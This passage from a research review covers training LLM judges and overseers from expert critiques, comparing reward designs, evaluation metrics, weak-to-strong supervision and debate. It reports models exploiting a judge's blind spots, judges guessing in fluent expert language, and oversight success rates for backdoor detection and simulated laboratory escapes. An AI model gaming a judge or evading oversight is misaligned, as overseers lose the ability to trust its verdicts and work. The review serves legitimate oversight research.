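The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which penalises a serious weakness more than an ordinary average would. A critique with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43 instead of 0.63. When every sampled judgement of a pair has the right verdict, the researchers train the judge to prefer the judgement with the best reasons over the one with the worst.

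An 8B Qwen judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on the same data selected by verdict alone. Neither test supplied any training data. JudgeBench gives credit only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders, so verdicts that depend on position rather than content earn none. However, models carry out the checks in DeCert, so a false claim that they accept can still earn a high score.

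### Human critiques as a standard

Instead of copying a human critique, a judge can write its own and earn a higher reward for making the same points. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use a reward of this form:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ measures the quality of the critique and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The judge can use any wording, and a good critique never makes up for a wrong verdict. When Wang and colleagues gave credit for critiques that ended in wrong verdicts, accuracy fell.

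In their version, $q$ is 1 if the F1 with the human critique exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Few datasets include human critiques, so they trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without one, and kept updating it as the judge changed. The second model mattered because rewarding critiques only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

With the full method, a 7B judge scored 73.8% on HelpSteer3, compared with 71.3% when only verdicts counted. Its average on six less familiar tests rose modestly, from 60.0% to 61.7%. The paper reports an overall average of 64.8% for this judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.

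EnGRICH uses human critiques to train a model that writes a checklist of points a good critique should make. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 0.67. It would have scored 0.75 if it had also omitted the point it got wrong, so the judge scores higher by leaving out a point than by misstating it.

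The checklist also helps when the judge reaches the wrong verdict in every attempt at a pair. The judge revises one attempt using the marked checklist, without seeing the right verdict. If the revision succeeds, it goes into the training data as though the judge had written it without help.

EnGRICH scored about two points higher on HelpSteer3, and at least three points higher on the other tests, than reinforcement learning on the same 60,000 verdicts. Its reward for critique quality also improved the reasons given for verdicts. Without that reward, the Gemma judge's share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. The gains can't be attributed to human critiques alone, because a strong Qwen model turned those critiques into the first checklists and labelled the examples used to train the marker.

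*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses human explanations to score individual tokens. The method works like SDFT, except that the teacher copy sees a person's one- or two-sentence explanation of the verdict instead of a demonstration. The table shows a 30B judge's results on chat from RM-Bench and on factuality and mathematics from RewardBench 2. Neither benchmark supplied training data.

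| Training | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Human reasons, all tokens | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Human reasons, selected tokens | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Human reasons helped most where the judge had to decide what mattered. Rewarding verdicts worked better on these mathematics questions, where correctness was the obvious criterion. In a sample of critiques, the names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens but accounted for 11% of the total difference between the two copies' predictions.

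The selected version ignores the 70% of tokens where the explanation most increases the teacher copy's certainty. In one case, the phrase "difficult to read" made the teacher copy almost certain to name "Readability" as a criterion. Hong and colleagues suggest that training on such tokens teaches the judge particular words instead of the underlying idea. Hidden information may also play a part, since the student cannot see the explanation and so has no basis for the same certainty. The choice of tokens matters, since ignoring a random 70% lowered the average to 79.6%.

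Even a critique with sound reasons may not help the model that receives it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that a judging model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but these helped the same writer model little more than smaller critics' critiques did. They then rewarded an 8B critic when it identified a real weakness, the writer followed its advice and that aspect of the text improved. This critic outperformed both a 120B critic without this training and critics rewarded only for the quality of the critique or of the final text. These rewards also came from a model, so they depend on its ability to recognize a real weakness.

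## What the findings imply for overseers trained on expert reasoning

Most of the models that lost ability in these experiments were solvers. An overseer that learns from expert reviews trains on the same loss, so it could lose ability too. But that inference depends on several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### The argument

1. The overseer learns by SFT on reviews that experts wrote.
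2. Some of the experts' verdicts depend on an insight that the overseer cannot reach from the submission.
3. On those submissions, the overseer with the lowest loss objects as often as the experts do, and in their phrases, without knowing which submissions deserve it.
4. On work that resembles the training reviews, the overseer can rely on features that went with rejection in the past. On new work, those features stop being informative.

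If all four premises hold, the overseer looks expert when developers test it on old kinds of work but fails on the new kinds they want it to judge.

### How far the premises hold for judges

Premise 1 describes a real plan. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hoped to identify what the most successful human judges do so that developers could train models to mimic it.

A reanalysis of an older experiment supports premise 2. In the experiment, people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, however, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Part of the success may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. A record of a judge doing this gives the student no method to copy, only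 facts that it either has or lacks.

Models also struggle to judge what they cannot solve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had fifteen models check one another's answers and found that checking ability generally rose with solving ability. Errors by strong models were harder to detect than those by weak ones. But none of this measures what share of real expert verdicts is beyond a given overseer's ability.

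The closest evidence for premise 3 comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer to a question was correct. Half the answers to familiar questions were right. For unfamiliar questions, one copy of the model was trained only on right answers and another only on wrong ones. As test questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards predicting that every answer was right, and the second towards predicting that every answer was wrong.

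Because these were verdicts, they directly support the claim about how often an overseer objects. The rate that matters is how often experts reject the kind of submissions the overseer cannot judge. If experts reject 10% of routine work and 50% of difficult work, an overseer can be expected to reject about half of the difficult work it cannot judge. The evidence for the claim about wording comes mainly from solvers, although Zouak and colleagues' critic also learned to write plausible disproofs of true theorems.

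The pattern in premise 4 appears in judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models on critiques GPT-4o wrote of paired solutions from older, weaker models. Every judge did worse on solutions from newer, stronger models. Nearly all also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training.

Imitation may not be why the judges lost accuracy on new questions. Judges trained with SFT usually lost the least, while those trained to prefer GPT-4o's right judgements over its wrong ones lost more. Both groups learned from GPT-4o's critiques, and the study had no judge trained on its own critiques for comparison. Strong models' errors are also harder for any judge to catch. Retraining the judges on the stronger models' solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.6 points, which suggests that they lost some accuracy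 because those solutions were unfamiliar. None of these experiments shows that judges fail on new work because expert reviews taught them to guess.

### Rejecting one submission in five

Suppose experts reject 20% of submissions and are always right. An overseer that cannot tell good work from bad rejects 20% at random and gives fluent reasons. Out of 1,000 submissions, it rejects 40 of the 200 bad ones and 160 of the 800 good ones, so it agrees with the experts on 680. The table compares it with an overseer that approves everything and with one that judges half the submissions perfectly and guesses on the rest.

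| Overseer | Agreement with experts | Bad work caught | Good work rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 20% at random | 68% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Judges half perfectly, guesses on the rest | 84% | 60% | 10% | 0.5 |

Training favours the guesser over an overseer that is confident everything is fine, because giving rejection a probability of 20% results in an average log loss of 0.50 on the verdict, while giving it 1% results in 0.93. Yet the overseers in the first two rows can be the same trained model. When the verdict comes first, sampling it makes the model reject a fifth of the work at random, while always taking the more probable verdict makes it approve everything. The second method raises agreement from 68% to 80% without changing the model.

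Youden's J is the share of bad work caught minus the share of good work rejected. It is 0 for any overseer whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using J or the equivalent balanced accuracy, $(J+1)/2$, which gives any such overseer 50%. They also show how J affects comparisons between models. If one model's work is bad 30% of the time and another's 10%, an overseer with a J of 0.5 rejects the first model's work only ten percentage points more often, and an overseer with a J of 0 rejects both models' work equally often.

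Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is also 0 for both the guesser and the approver, but Collot and colleagues object that it depends on how common bad work is. Macro-F1, another common choice, is 0.50 for the guesser and 0.44 for the approver, so overseers who can't tell good work from bad don't all get the same score.

J gives the two error rates equal weight, which may not suit an overseer. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, also with 20% bad work, the judge with the higher J caught ten more bad items per thousand and wrongly flagged twenty more good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed flaw is compared with a false flag.

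J also doesn't measure whether the reasons for a rejection are correct. If expert objections fall into ten equally common types, the guesser will name the real flaw in only about 4 of the 40 bad submissions it catches. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked the reasons directly in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which violated exactly one of the user's criteria. The models named the violated criterion in 98% of the bad recommendations they caught.

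The same study shows why the share of good work rejected matters. The auditors caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, whether or not the recommendation came with an account of how someone had checked it. But as that account grew more detailed, the share of sound recommendations rejected by the most susceptible auditor rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two strongest auditors barely changed.

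The overseer in the table's last row has an overall J of 0.5, but its J is 1 on the work it can judge and 0 on the rest. A test set made from old reviews might contain mostly work it can judge, so developers would need to report J separately for new subjects and for work by stronger models.

A judge's consistent mistakes are worse for training than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them. A judge that guesses gives the model mostly noise. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning against different judges. In 18 of 20 pairs of judges, the models were more willing to answer new questions on which only their own judge would have rewarded a wrong answer.

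### Checking and producing

A verdict is much shorter than a solution, but errors can still compound over the many checks that may be needed to reach it. A reviewer who performs each of 50 checks correctly 98% of the time will get through a sound proof without a false alarm only 36% of the time. The imitation gap can also appear without a long chain of reasoning, since the student in the divisor example failed on a single token.

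Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it, and they retained the ability to recognize it better when later trained on unrelated facts. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models could confirm both the old answer and the new one, and an overseer that did the same would approve outdated claims.

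Davidson and colleagues distinguish recognizing a fact from checking a computation or judging a work of art. Checking a computation can be far easier than doing it. For example, an overseer can test a claim that the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$ without multiplying them, by choosing a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A wrong $C$ fails this test at least half the time, so it passes five independent tests at most about 3% of the time.

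*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses this test as an example of how a limited reviewer can verify an argument it could not produce. The paper's guarantee requires known limits on how often each check passes a false claim and how often the reviewer makes a mistake. Few reviews of essays or research plans come with such limits. The example still suggests that experts should write down procedures an overseer can carry out, such as the random test, because a verdict like "This product is wrong" teaches it nothing it can repeat.

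A large overseer might also acquire an expert's method with enough training, since Ren and colleagues' 14B student eventually gained from long traces that their 1.7B student never learned to use. But the largest of Singh and colleagues' judges, with 24B parameters, had the biggest drop on new questions under every training recipe. Extra computation also doesn't supply facts that only the expert knows.

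Expert reviews are worth collecting because they may be the only evidence available where no program can check an answer, but that doesn't necessarily mean overseers should learn to copy them. In the experiments on HelpSteer3, judges learned more when human critiques helped to grade the judges' own attempts than when the judges reproduced the critiques.

### Christiano on mimicry

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described much of this problem in a series of posts from around 2016. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), he points out that imitation is more common than it looks, because translation systems copy human translators and image classifiers copy human labellers.

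Arbital's *Against mimicry* considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This design is attractive because the system would never scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But a machine may be unable to do what the user does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over exactly as the person does, so its best imitation is to knock them over every time.

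This follows from the losses in the earlier sections. The robot cannot make a three-second success more probable, so SFT can only teach it to imitate the failures. Under the reverse KL, a robot that always fails has a divergence of $-\ln 0.05$, or 3.0, while one that ever stacks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the person never stacks slowly. Similarly, an overseer's only reliable way to find a flaw might be a slow series of checks that no expert would write down, while the expert's stock objections are easy to reproduce.

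Christiano was less worried about experts who see more than the machine does, because he expected the machine to predict the expert's behaviour from what it can see. Later work by Weihs and colleagues suggests this was too optimistic, because averaging over what the expert might have seen can produce a useless policy.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the expert adapt to the learner. An evaluator, Eva, tries to tell whether work was done by a person, Hugh, or a machine, Arthur. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he looks for methods that Arthur can manage. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which only the person can collect stars. If Eva learns that any player who collects a star is human, Arthur may waste the game chasing stars. Hugh should stop collecting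 them and score points in other ways.

For reviews, this would mean that experts find flaws using steps the overseer can also take. The method reaches only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the expert's and the overseer's abilities, which can be smaller than either set. It would miss a flaw that the expert can find only by insight and the overseer only by brute calculation. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also predicts that experts will need AI help to find steps a machine can copy.

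### Weak supervisors and strong models

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student is the more capable model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts how Burns et al. (2023) trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The student outperformed its supervisor, even though training rewarded it for matching the supervisor's mistakes. Proposed explanations include the student's greater capacity and ending training before it learns all of those mistakes.

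This is encouraging for an overseer that already has the ability to judge and only needs training to use it. It does not help with premise 2, where the overseer lacks the insight that the labels would bring out. *Trust Functions* (2026) improves such training by predicting which weak labels are correct and discarding the others. A filter for expert reviews would instead have to predict whether the overseer can follow the expert's reasoning.

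A weak overseer may still be useful if it doesn't have to make the final judgment. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticized a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. With a 1.7B critic, an 8B model's accuracy on two years of AIME problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, or by two problems out of sixty. On IFEval, a 14B model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% with a 3.8B critic. But the 14B model reached 68.3% even when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so much of the gain probably came from having a second try. The paper's training method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct, which requires known answers.

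In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a weak judge the final decision and added a stronger critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings on programming and logic problems, mostly by stopping the judge from endorsing wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Fluent expert phrasing could encourage judges to do this, though the study did not test that.

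The success of oversight also depends on how much stronger the overseen model is than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each model supervised a slightly stronger one. They used Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 9%. For a 400-point gap in general capability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% at finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory. These estimates come from games between prompted models, so the exact figures may mean little for trained overseers. The wide range suggests that the choice of task matters at least as much as the size of the gap.

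### Four ways to use the experts

| Design | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer copies the expert's trace | Expert reviews | It guesses in expert language where it cannot follow the reasoning |
| The overseer rewrites the trace in its own steps | Expert reviews and an overseer that can fill in what they omit | It argues backwards from a verdict it has already seen |
| Developers reward the overseer's own checks | Submissions with known flaws or known answers | It earns rewards for lucky verdicts, and its skill may not carry over to work without known answers |
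| Experts mark the overseer's attempts | Expert time throughout training | It learns to persuade the experts, or never makes the useful check that they would have rewarded |

Training an overseer to copy expert reasoning is the simplest design, and it is reasonable where the overseer can carry out the steps. Where it cannot, developers could replace the expert's verdict with an admission of ignorance. Kang and colleagues trained a model this way by changing the answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer when new questions were unfamiliar. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model's admissions no longer reflected what it knew. Developers would therefore have to test the overseer on each submission before training.

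As with expert solutions, a rewritten review can look complete even when the overseer could not have found the flaw without the answer. A safeguard would be to give a fresh copy of the overseer only the rewritten checks, without the verdict, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

Rewarding an overseer for its own checks avoids the need to imitate experts, but the mix of submissions matters. Suppose 80% are sound and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. An overseer that cannot tell sound submissions from flawed ones averages 0.8 by approving everything and 0.68 by approving a random 80%, the experts' approval rate. Reinforcement learning would therefore push it towards approving everything. With equal numbers of sound and flawed submissions, both strategies average 0.5, and the overseer can earn more only by learning to tell them apart.

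The mix of sound and flawed work also affects whether the overseer learns to admit ignorance. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and it learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Under the same rewards, an overseer that approved everything would average $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ if 80% of the work were sound, which is better than abstaining. If only half were sound, it would average −0.5, so abstaining would be better.

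Expert marks can extend this training to work that no program can grade, but experts make mistakes too. In one of Recchia and colleagues' studies, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when they were wrong. Experts also have to mark new work throughout training, because the overseer's mistakes change as it learns.

None of these studies compares all four designs on the same reviews, but the evidence favours first training the overseer with rewards on work whose flaws are known. Experts would then be paid to mark its attempts on work whose flaws aren't known, using existing expert reviews as a marking guide. The known flaws would have to resemble the ones that matter, because an overseer that catches nearly every slip in algebra may still approve a proof that rests on a false lemma.
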